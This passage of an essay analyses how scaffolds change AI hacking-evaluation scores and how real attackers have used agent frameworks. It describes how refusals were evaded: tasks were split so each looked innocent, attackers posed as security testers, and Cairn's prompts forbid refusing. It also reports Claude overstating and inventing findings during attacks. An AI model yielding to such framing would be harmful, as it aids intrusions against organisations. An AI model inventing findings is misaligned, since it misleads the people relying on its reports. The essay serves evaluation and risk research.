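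Such tasks are becoming scarce. AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit on its narrow hacking tasks and uses a simple scaffold, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to measure the models' abilities. It acknowledges that these choices understate what the models could do with stronger scaffolds. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be nearing saturation and calls for tests with active defenders. Happe and Cito say their practice network leaves little room to measure further progress.

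Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test with more room for scores to rise, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest group, "Elite". A scaffold could still raise scores in any of these groups, although one that only halves mistakes might not be enough to solve any Elite challenges.

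### Gains on harder targets

ARTEMIS is the best example from hacking of a scaffold that improves results on a hard target but not on an easier one. Lin and colleagues tested agents and ten security professionals on the university network, and gave each valid finding points for its technical difficulty and the harm it could cause. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, Codex 38.6, and CyAgent, the scaffold from the Cybench study, 19.4. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4.

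On Cybench, ARTEMIS made hardly any difference. With GPT-5, it solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%. The percentages match 18 and 17 successes out of 37, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. Both agents failed on about half the tasks, so there was room for improvement. ARTEMIS probably helped so little because each Cybench task involves a single small target and doesn't require much of what ARTEMIS adds, such as dividing up the work, taking notes and keeping an attack going for hours.

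Persistence may account for much of ARTEMIS's gain on the live network. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers counted ten of them. Restarting Codex until it had also worked for ten hours would have been a useful control. If that had closed the gap, a newer model that keeps working without being prompted to continue could make the part of ARTEMIS that keeps the model running unnecessary.

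Another part of ARTEMIS's advantage was that its models never refused to attack the network, while the same models refused when run in Claude Code and MAPTA. Greater skill doesn't make a model more willing to attack, so a scaffold that gets around refusals could still matter however capable models become.

Changing the models inside ARTEMIS had a larger effect than changing the scaffold. A second version used Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work and several models from three companies as supervisors. It scored 95.2, which was 42 points more than the GPT-5 version and better than nine of the ten professionals. Each version had only one scored run, so chance could explain part of these gaps. The models date from 2025, and the experiment doesn't show whether ARTEMIS would help GPT-6.2 Astra as much as it helped GPT-5.

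In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the claim about stronger models more directly, though not on hacking. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds and allowed three attempts per question. One scaffold used a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

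Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the strongest models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds, but the results did not support this. On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of three Claude models, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5. But on the harder questions, it was 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 14 for Opus and 6 for GPT-5.5. The mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 10 on the harder questions, smaller than the gaps of two stronger models, Gemini and Opus.

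A software fault had stopped some of the Claude runs, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. When Starace excluded the affected runs, Opus had a gap of 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. This resembles the worked example, where the scaffold helps a strong model little on short tasks and a lot on long ones. The structured scaffolds also recovered from errors more often on the harder questions, which suggests that Opus still needed some help with error recovery.

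The 28-point figure needs some caution. Starace also analyzed only the questions that every model-scaffold combination had completed at least once, and the gaps stayed close to the original ones, which were 13 and 14 points for Opus. The simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of its deficit. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help more when the model can't do its usual planning first.

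Small gaps in this study mean very little, because each gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, which can never be negative and which chance alone will usually make positive. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points are therefore compatible with the choice of scaffold making almost no difference. The results contradict the idea that scaffold gaps reliably shrink as models improve, but they don't establish that the gaps grow.

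The consulting firm Booz Allen found a much larger effect when it tested 18 models on a defended company network in 2026. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, each model issued one command at a time without supporting software. Claude Mythos scored 80 and took full control of the network. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen connected it to an attack scaffold.

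If the result is right, a scaffold can still close a 67-point gap between two recent models. But the scaffold's hacking knowledge may account for only part of that, because Booz Allen had deliberately removed everything around the models, including things that an ordinary coding agent provides. PentestGPT V2's developers also found a large gain over a raw command line, but most of it disappeared when Dhakal and colleagues compared the scaffold with plain Codex instead. Running Sonnet 5 in Claude Code would show how much of the improvement needed a scaffold built for attacks. Booz Allen also sells a product for stopping autonomous attacks, so it has an interest in concluding that cheap software can make ordinary models dangerous.

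In the same tests, every model scored close to the maximum on finding a planted flaw. The Next Web reports that all nine leading models scored zero on finding a real flaw in a large software library, although the same article elsewhere credits Anthropic's models with spotting it. A modest improvement from a scaffold would be hard to detect on tasks this easy or this hard.

Professional evaluators still try different scaffolds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of the best-performing scaffold on FrontierCyber. Reporting the best score makes sense for estimating what an attacker could achieve, but that score alone doesn't show how much worse the other scaffolds did.

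### Scaffolds that models write

A scaffold can remain useful even as people write less of it. ARTEMIS is already a partial example. When its supervisor assigns a task, a separate module writes instructions for the agent that will carry it out, so the researchers don't have to write a prompt for every kind of attack. But they designed the module and decided when it runs.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex follow fixed rules on matters like when to shorten their history and how much to reason. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, argue that the agent often knows more about its current task than the people who chose those rules. Their system, ext, lets the agent write its own rules. Before the software loads a new rule, a verifier has to prove that the rule stays within preset limits, much as Linux's eBPF feature checks small programs before running them inside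 the operating system.

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 had to build a social media server while keeping no more than 100,000 tokens of history at a time. Whether it finished depended on when the history was compacted. Claude Code ends a session if the history fills up again immediately after compaction three times in a row. This rule is sensible in general, but it can stop a long job that is still making progress. The demonstration had only one run per set-up and involved programming rather than hacking.

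Other evidence on this kind of self-improvement is mixed, with large gains in the ARC-AGI-3 games but no average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks.

In hacking, the closest example so far is the set of tools that the Astra models built on Zero Energy. The models wrote these tools during the attack, so the tools count towards the models' own ability and not as hidden human work. Having the right tools could therefore help as much as ever while the human share of the result falls.

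## Should the test use only scaffolds that attackers could obtain?

A scaffold can help an attacker only if the attacker can get it. Evaluators often justify heavy elicitation by saying that attackers could do the same. The UK's AI Security Institute wants to represent different attackers by varying how it elicits a model. Whether the evaluators' justification works depends on the attacker and on the claim the test is meant to support.

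When a test is used to support a claim about risk, help from evaluators is fair if the relevant attacker could buy, download or build the same thing. Almost any attacker could get Claude Code and Kali Linux. A private scaffold that took a research group a year to build is fair only if the attacker could build something similar.

Who supplies the help doesn't matter to a claim about autonomy. The two-account workflow on the library site is human problem-solving whether the evaluators wrote it or a criminal downloaded it for free, although a criminal who has it is just as dangerous whoever wrote it.

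Limiting a test to scaffolds that attackers could obtain makes it better evidence about risk, but not about autonomy. The limit must also specify which attacker it assumes and as of what date, because attackers differ in what they can obtain, and publishing a scaffold makes it available to more of them.

### Uplift for one attacker

Let *W* be the share of targets that an attacker can break into with the model and the best scaffold the attacker can obtain. Let *B* be the share that the same attacker can break into without the model. The uplift is then

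*U* = *W* − *B*.

Suppose a model with a free scaffold lets a novice break into 60% of a group of sites like the library's, compared with 5% using ordinary scanning software. The novice's uplift is 55 points. A professional who breaks into 70% by hand might reach 75% with the same model and scaffold, an uplift of only 5 points. But the professional might also finish in a day instead of a month, so evaluators need to compare time and the number of targets as well as success rates.

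*B* includes everything the attacker's existing software can do. If a fixed rule could do the model's job in Incalmo, for example, the toolkit would still be dangerous, but the model would add little uplift.

### Four attackers

The table compares four kinds of attacker by the scaffolds they could match. The times in the first two rows fit cases described below. The last two rows are estimates, because skilled groups and states rarely reveal their tools.

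| Attacker | What the attacker can obtain | Evaluators' scaffolds within reach | How soon after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public agent | A coding agent, or a free attack framework with its default prompts | Plain Codex or Claude Code | At once |
| Criminal using open-source tools | The same, plus published attack tools and stolen access to models | Most published scaffolds, as released | Hours to a few months |
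| Skilled team that builds its own scaffold | Custom code, exploits for known flaws, and copies of common targets | Incalmo with new exploits, and designs described only in papers | Days to months |
| State | All of this, plus secret flaws, spies and a large budget | Probably all of them | Possibly before publication |

The attacker's skill matters even when a scaffold is publicly available. The public version of Incalmo includes exploits only for its own benchmark, so a novice who downloads it can attack few real networks, while a skilled team can add exploits for whatever its target runs. An evaluator who tests Incalmo with all the exploits it needs is therefore simulating the skilled team.

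On some tasks, having a custom scaffold may make little difference to an attacker. The specialised systems that Dhakal and colleagues examined scored less than ten points above plain Codex on the XBOW tasks, so a novice with a coding agent would not have been far behind a team with its own scaffold.

Criminals can get hold of a scaffold very soon after it is published. *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (Check Point Research, September 2025) describes HexStrike-AI, a new framework that directs more than 150 specialised agents. The security company reports that, within hours of the framework's release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws. People on these forums have reasons to boast, so their posts are better evidence of interest than of successful attacks.

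Network data give a firmer date for another framework, CyberStrikeAI, which connects a model to more than 100 security tools and includes predefined roles and skills. Its developer first posted the code on November 8, 2025. According to Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, 21 internet addresses ran it between January 20, 2026, about ten weeks later, and February 26. Some of those addresses may have belonged to legitimate testers, but one belonged to a criminal whose attacks Amazon had already exposed.

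Attackers can also keep a scaffold after its developer withdraws it. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook discontinued the free version of CyberStrikeAI in November 2026 because attackers had abused it. Copies that other people had made remained available. Anyone with a copy can connect it to a newer model, so an old scaffold may become more dangerous without any change to its code.

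### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of an attacker building a scaffold. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

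The attackers had built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The framework tracked the attack's progress, combined results and decided when to move to the next phase. To get Claude to cooperate, the attackers pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

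Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs, including network scanners and password crackers. The group wrote code mainly to connect these tools to Claude. Unlike Incalmo, which takes exploits from a database, this system had Claude write its own attack code for the flaws it found. A criminal could have downloaded most of the parts, but combining them into a working system took skill.

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and had to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours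 extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing it. The human share of the time in these two examples was between about 1% and 14%.

None of these figures appears to include the work of building the framework. Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share on the speed, number and pattern of requests during the attacks, which don't show how long people had prepared. Suppose people contributed 150 hours to a campaign and AI agents 850, so the human share was 15%. If people had also spent 200 hours building the framework, their share would rise to 350 of 1,200 hours, or 29%. Hours of human and machine work are not really equivalent, but the example shows how much the percentage can depend on whether preparation is counted.

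Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery. The attackers had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security specialists doubted the account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) notes that many people in the industry found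 the AI's role unclear.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* includes a broader objection among the sceptics' reasons: agents could not yet carry out attacks with many steps without human help, and did not automate attacks much better than existing tools. Later results have greatly weakened this objection. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the whole attack on AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, although it is a different model and was tested a year later. Beaumont's criticism still holds, because outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% figure without the evidence behind it.

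### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Anthropic later studied a much larger group of attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

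About 80% of these attackers used Claude Code, so a plain agent was the normal starting point. Most used AI to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out. Some 67% had it write malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, the task Incalmo helps with most. Those who did had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but say better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and knew a good deal about, so it may miss those who hide well or use other companies' models.

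Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that skill was a poor guide to an attacker's risk. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic concludes that the scaffold is a more lasting way to identify dangerous attackers, because attackers with higher risk scores design systems that link the stages of an attack with little human input.

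This conclusion is plausible, but the 832 accounts support it less than a reader might expect from so many. The main example is the 2025 espionage group, which received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk attackers. ATT&CK has no category for linking stages together automatically, so technique counts cannot measure scaffold quality. Guru and colleagues say that the highest-risk attackers differ from others mainly in which techniques they ask the model to help with for now, but expect the scaffold to become the main difference later.

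### Free frameworks in real attacks

The criminal whom Team Cymru found running CyberStrikeAI had limited skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that this Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords and login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, without exploiting any flaws in the devices. The attacker used AI services to write the plans and many of the tools.

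Some of those plans cited academic research on AI hacking agents, so published studies do reach criminals. But having the research did not give this attacker the researchers' skill. The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, could not repair an exploit that didn't work, and moved on when a network was well protected. An evaluation with an expert-built scaffold would have overestimated what this attacker could do to any one company. It might still have underestimated the number of victims, because the attacker reached them by repeating a simple attack.

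A more capable group used Cairn, a free framework in which a model repeatedly reviews what it has confirmed, chooses one action and carries it out. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained access or took data at ten. The agents' starting instructions often contained little more than the target's web domain and a brief statement of the goal. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered the campaign and believes that one operator or a small team ran it.

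Many of these operations were probably autonomous in the sense that nobody intervened during the run, but the attackers had supplied a lot in advance. Their version of Cairn contained a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. For one target, somebody had already collected the addresses of remote-access gateways, group names and shared passwords, and put them into the task. An evaluator who gave an agent such information would be criticized for solving part of the problem, but here an attacker had it. A test with similar help would therefore be a fair measure of risk, but it would overstate the model's autonomy, because somebody else had gathered the information.

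The attackers also tried different models, as evaluators do. They used the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4, and switched to a stronger version of DeepSeek for some targets where the weaker one had failed. None of these models refused to take part. Cairn's standard prompts already tell the model never to refuse, and the attackers added a false statement that every job was an authorised test. This answers part of Tentler's doubt about the 2025 campaign, at least for models with weaker safeguards than Claude's.

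Another free framework, Artex, spread widely in the autumn of 2026. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of open-source platforms that security teams use to test their own defences. Sabin's *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026) reports an FBI warning that some attackers using Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike saw one group use Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and Amazon saw attackers steal access to AI models and use it to pay for further attacks. An evaluator who bases a spending limit on what a poor criminal could afford may therefore set it too low.

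States and criminals increasingly use the same kind of software. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen both state-backed and criminal groups adopt frameworks with several agents. Attackers are also using CyberStrikeAI in more elaborate ways. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one campaign with 44 agents. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the number of AI hacking tools visible on the internet at about 4,200 at the end of November. That is far more than the 21 addresses Team Cymru found in February, but Team Cymru counted only one tool, and not every copy belongs to a criminal.

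These cases suggest that specialised scaffolds are not limited to researchers. They can also help evaluators choose which scaffold to use. A reasonable test of what a criminal could do in late 2026 would run the model in Cairn or Artex as released, and then again with the kind of skills and prior information that real attackers have added.

### 200 hours for ten tasks or a thousand targets

Critics of elicitation often point to the time researchers spend on a scaffold. If a team spends 200 hours building one and tests it on ten tasks, that is 20 hours of human work per task, and a skilled person might have solved many of the tasks by hand in less time. To these critics, the team seems to have done a lot of work to get a machine to repeat what people already know.

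If a scaffold takes 200 hours to build and an attacker uses it against 1,000 targets, the preparation averages 12 minutes per target. This is the main reason an evaluator concerned about risk cannot dismiss a result just because the preparation took a long time. An attacker who downloads the finished scaffold spends even less time, since other people have already done the 200 hours of work.

The calculation assumes that the scaffold transfers, meaning that it works on new targets without much change. If an attacker spends *H* hours building it and another *a* hours adapting it to each of *n* targets, and it succeeds on a share *t* of them, then

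human hours per successful attack = (*H* + *an*)/(*tn*).

If a scaffold takes 200 hours to build (*H* = 200) and works on all 1,000 targets (*n* = 1,000) without adaptation, each success takes 12 minutes of human work. If it needs six minutes of adaptation per target and succeeds on only 5% of them, the attacker spends 300 hours on 50 successes, or six hours each, which may still be profitable. But if every target needs another 200 hours of work, reusing the scaffold saves nothing, and 1,000 targets would take about 200,000 hours.

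Unlike evaluators, attackers can choose targets that suit the scaffold. A benchmark counts every unsolved task as a failure. The FortiGate attacker moved on when an attack failed, so a method that failed on most networks could still produce hundreds of victims. An agent with a low average score on varied tasks may therefore have a high success rate against one common weakness.

A spy who wants information from one particular ministry has less choice of target and must spend all 200 hours on that ministry. A state may be willing to spend that much time, or far more, so the preparation time does not rule out the risk either. It mainly affects how many organisations an attacker can threaten at once.

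### What an attacker can add for $36

Attackers can modify the scaffolds they obtain. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how far someone with a small computing budget could improve an agent. They started with an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks, then improved the agent in five ways.

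The first two methods need no new ideas, since the attacker only makes more attempts or allows more steps per attempt. In the third, the model rewrites its opening instructions after every failure. In the fourth, the attacker trains the model further on its own successful attempts. In the last, the model proposes new workflows and records how well each one scored on practice tasks.

The main test used 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF, with 54 others for practice. The original agent solved 58% in a single attempt. Rewriting the instructions worked best within a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. It raised the score by more than 40%, to above 81% if the increase is relative to the original score. It also beat making the same number of attempts with unchanged instructions.

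However, part of the gain comes from comparing different numbers of attempts. The 58% is the score for one attempt, while the improved score for rewriting instructions counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Rewriting should instead be compared with repeated attempts, and its advantage over those was smaller. The model is also old, and stronger agents have since solved nearly all of InterCode-CTF, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current systems. The study is still useful for showing which improvements take few resources.

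Training gave a clearer sign of transfer. Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 successful attempts at the practice tasks, and it then did better on the 36 unseen ones. Too much training made its solutions less varied, so extra attempts helped less. Both sets of tasks came from the same high-school competition, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. This kind of training requires a model with downloadable weights, but an attacker can rewrite prompts or workflows for almost any model.

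How much these methods help depends on whether the attacker can start again. Attackers can try unlimited times from the same starting point against a program on their own computer, but may have only one good attempt at a login page that locks an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues argue that attackers who can't start again have to improve the agent beforehand, perhaps on a copy of the target, which usually takes more computing. They advise evaluators to assess the two situations separately, and to keep raising the numbers of attempts and steps until the score stops improving.

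Having many similar targets can substitute for a reset. The FortiGate attacker could fail on one company's device and try the next, so a lockout at one company mattered little.

Wei and colleagues gave their simulated attacker no outside knowledge and no stronger model, because outside help makes it unclear whether the model contributed to the risk. That is a sensible way to isolate the model's share, but it makes the attacker less realistic, since a real one could download Cairn, add a set of skills and copy a better prompt from a paper. The $36 result therefore shows what an attacker can gain without these aids, all of which the attacker-available standard would allow.

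### Why a high score is not yet a high risk

Even a test with the right scaffold measures only part of the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, divide a risk assessment into identifying how somebody could misuse a model, estimating how often that will happen, and estimating the harm. A benchmark helps with the first of these and some of the second. They also note that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of many that attackers might use, and that attackers may build better ones.

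How often attackers adopt a tool also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill and helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it enables. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give fraudulent emails as a cautionary example. Language models write them well, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported cases in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, probably because writing the emails was not what had limited the criminals.

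When they published this argument, there was little evidence of AI agents in real attacks, so they could reasonably ask whether the threat researchers were studying would ever appear. The campaigns of 2026 largely show that it has. They also support the argument's main point, because adoption depended heavily on price, ease of use and the number of targets. Unit 42 found that AI had increased the volume of attacks in the Cairn campaign but not their complexity. The attacks used familiar flaws, including the kind on the library site.

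A test of difficult attacks could have missed this danger. GLM 5.2, which ran 13 of the 25 Cairn operations, completed an average of only 11 of the 32 steps in the attack on AISI's simulated company network. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have rated the model as weak, though it was good enough to use against real organisations with simple flaws. A test could also overstate the danger if an agent solved very hard tasks at a price that no criminal would pay.

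### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union has made part of the attacker-available standard a commitment for AI companies in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as scaffolds, tools, further training, prompts and larger computing budgets. Companies must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario under study. Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model, for instance by using an equivalent scaffold. If customers will run a model in a coding agent,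 a test without one would fall short of this requirement.

These are minimum requirements, so a company may give its model more help than attackers could. The Code's definition of elicitation refers to the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", which also supports looking for the highest realistic score. The Code does not require companies to report how much of that score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. A result can therefore satisfy the Code as evidence of risk without clearly showing the model's own ability.

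The terms on elicitation do not say which attackers a company has to consider. The scenarios it develops determine that, so a company that imagined only novices would have to match a less capable attacker than one that included states. The general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits this freedom because it applies whichever attacker the company chooses.

Elsewhere the Code does describe an attacker in detail. Companies have to protect their models from theft by groups comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Although this description doesn't apply to elicitation, it would also be a useful standard for a skilled team. Ten people working full time for three months have about 4,800 hours, enough to build the 200-hour scaffold 24 times.

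Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's terms with what eight developers have reported about their tests. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and several attempts per task in tests on biological and other weapons. These practices make a test less likely to underestimate a model, but they do not show that a company has matched a particular attacker. The company would have to name the attacker and compare its own scaffold, budget and working time with what that attacker could have.

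Time is the hardest of these to match. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while attackers can keep improving their scaffolds for as long as the model is available.

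## What should a study report about the help it gave?

A reader can separate the model's work from the researchers' only if the researchers describe what they did before the run. The EU's code does not require companies to separate the two, and most guidance for other evaluators is voluntary. Published studies therefore differ greatly in how much they disclose.

### What studies of hacking agents disclose

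*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers that describe 18 AI hacking systems. The papers appeared between 2023 and May 2025 and include the one-day study, its zero-day successor, Cybench and an early version of the Incalmo study. The models they used are out of date, but the review shows which details researchers in this field thought worth reporting.

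The review's table shows no baseline for about half of the 18 systems. Developers compared seven systems with an earlier AI hacking system, in five cases PentestGPT, and Fang and colleagues used the scanners ZAP and Metasploit as baselines in two of their papers. None of the listed baselines is a general-purpose coding agent, so a reader could learn that a new hacking system beat an older one but not whether either was better than a plain agent. Even a reported baseline can mislead if its settings are missing. Happe and Cito point out that ZAP's "baseline scan" stops after one minute by default, which is too short to test a site properly.

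The review's table gives the number of runs for 14 of the 18 systems, ranging from one to ten with a median of five. Only about half of the papers state how long a run could last. Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps, but they base these numbers on the averages in the papers rather than on a calculation of what a test needs. An agent with a 40% success rate will still fail all five runs about 8% of the time, and 32 steps would be far too few for the long network attacks that AISI now tests.

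Happe and Cito do not count how many papers ran ablations or published their prompts, and their recommendations include neither practice. They found that every paper analysed its agent's errors, but the system's own developers always did the analysis. Developers are best placed to understand why their system failed, but they also have the most reason to overlook their own contribution when it succeeds.

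### How far published tests are from the frontier

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a much larger audit of language model tests in medicine, law, programming, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. The researchers used an AI model to sort and code 18,574 papers. In the September 2026 version, they could process the full text of 4,766 papers and had only titles and abstracts for the rest. Starace cites an earlier version as an audit of 4,766 papers.

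For each paper, they calculated

gap = *F* − *E*,

where *F* is the score of the strongest model available to the public when the researchers ran their test, and *E* is the score of the strongest model they tested. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

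The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18% of the full texts state when the researchers ran the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that it was 180 days before publication. With no assumed delay, the median gap rises to 14.84 points, and with a one-year delay it falls to 3.83. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52 points. Published tests seem to lag behind the best models, but the headline figure may overstate the lag.

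Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider problem the "publication elicitation gap", but this gap counts only differences between models, not differences in prompts or scaffolds. It is zero for any study that runs the newest model, whether the prompt is a single bare question or includes the answers.

Their counts of disclosed settings are more useful for judging human help. In the full texts, 72% of papers described their prompting strategy where it applied. Only 21% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools stated whether it had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied. The share was 0.6% for papers from 2023 and 3% for those from 2026. Studies of hacking agents probably state tool access more often, since the agents can hardly work without tools.

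Gringras and Salahshoor worry mostly that studies underestimate AI. They estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, so a weak result from an old model with poor settings can look like a limit of the whole technology. Small handicaps can add up. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 10% and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. But unreported settings can also hide too much help, because readers can't tell whether the researchers held the model back or solved part of the task for it.

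### What the official checklists ask for

The AI Security Institute asks its own researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot before an elicitation experiment. Reporting the baseline alongside the final score shows readers how much the later changes helped. If the agent on the library site gets the flag in 20% of runs with a simple prompt and 60% with the final one, the changes to the prompt added 40 percentage points. A pilot is a small trial that can reveal broken equipment. It might have caught the connection problem that spoiled Claude Code's score in Palisade's second contest.

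The checklist also covers data leakage, which occurs when information about the test tasks gets into the development work. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guidance discussed earlier, gives a procedure that it credits to the UK protocol. Evaluators divide the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. They explore by hand with two to five tasks, tune the set-up on 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

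Dividing tasks this way is difficult with the small benchmarks common in hacking research. In a study of 15 flaws, the final test would have three or four, so a single success would change the score by at least 25 points. The 104 XBOW tasks would leave about 26 for the final test. If the true success rate were 67%, chance would typically move the score on those 26 by about nine points, as much as the difference between some of the systems compared earlier. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. Researchers with few tasks could instead tune on a different benchmark and keep all their tasks for the final test.

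A study should also report its failed attempts. Researchers at the AI Security Institute share negative results with colleagues so that nobody repeats the same work. Readers outside the institute need those results to know how many set-ups the researchers tried before the one they reported. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record every setting they tried or discarded, explain the final choice, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run.

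NAAIMES does not cover agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about scaffolds and test environments, though many of its practices also suit agents. For those questions, it refers evaluators to several other documents, including a NIST draft that does cover agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March. One of the draft's three parts deals with analysing and reporting results, but evaluators do not have to follow it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* says that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. In hacking tests, readers can easily confuse two notions of performance by comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's success rate in single runs.

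AI companies report their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that these reports often left out basic details of the test methods. Some companies had changed a published benchmark without clearly explaining how. When a model scored low, readers sometimes couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability, the company had elicited it poorly, or safeguards had blocked its answers. In hacking tests, even the scaffold's name can be hard to find, as with the one Anthropic used for Claude 4. These examples date from 2025, and the criticisms may not apply to all of the many system cards published since.

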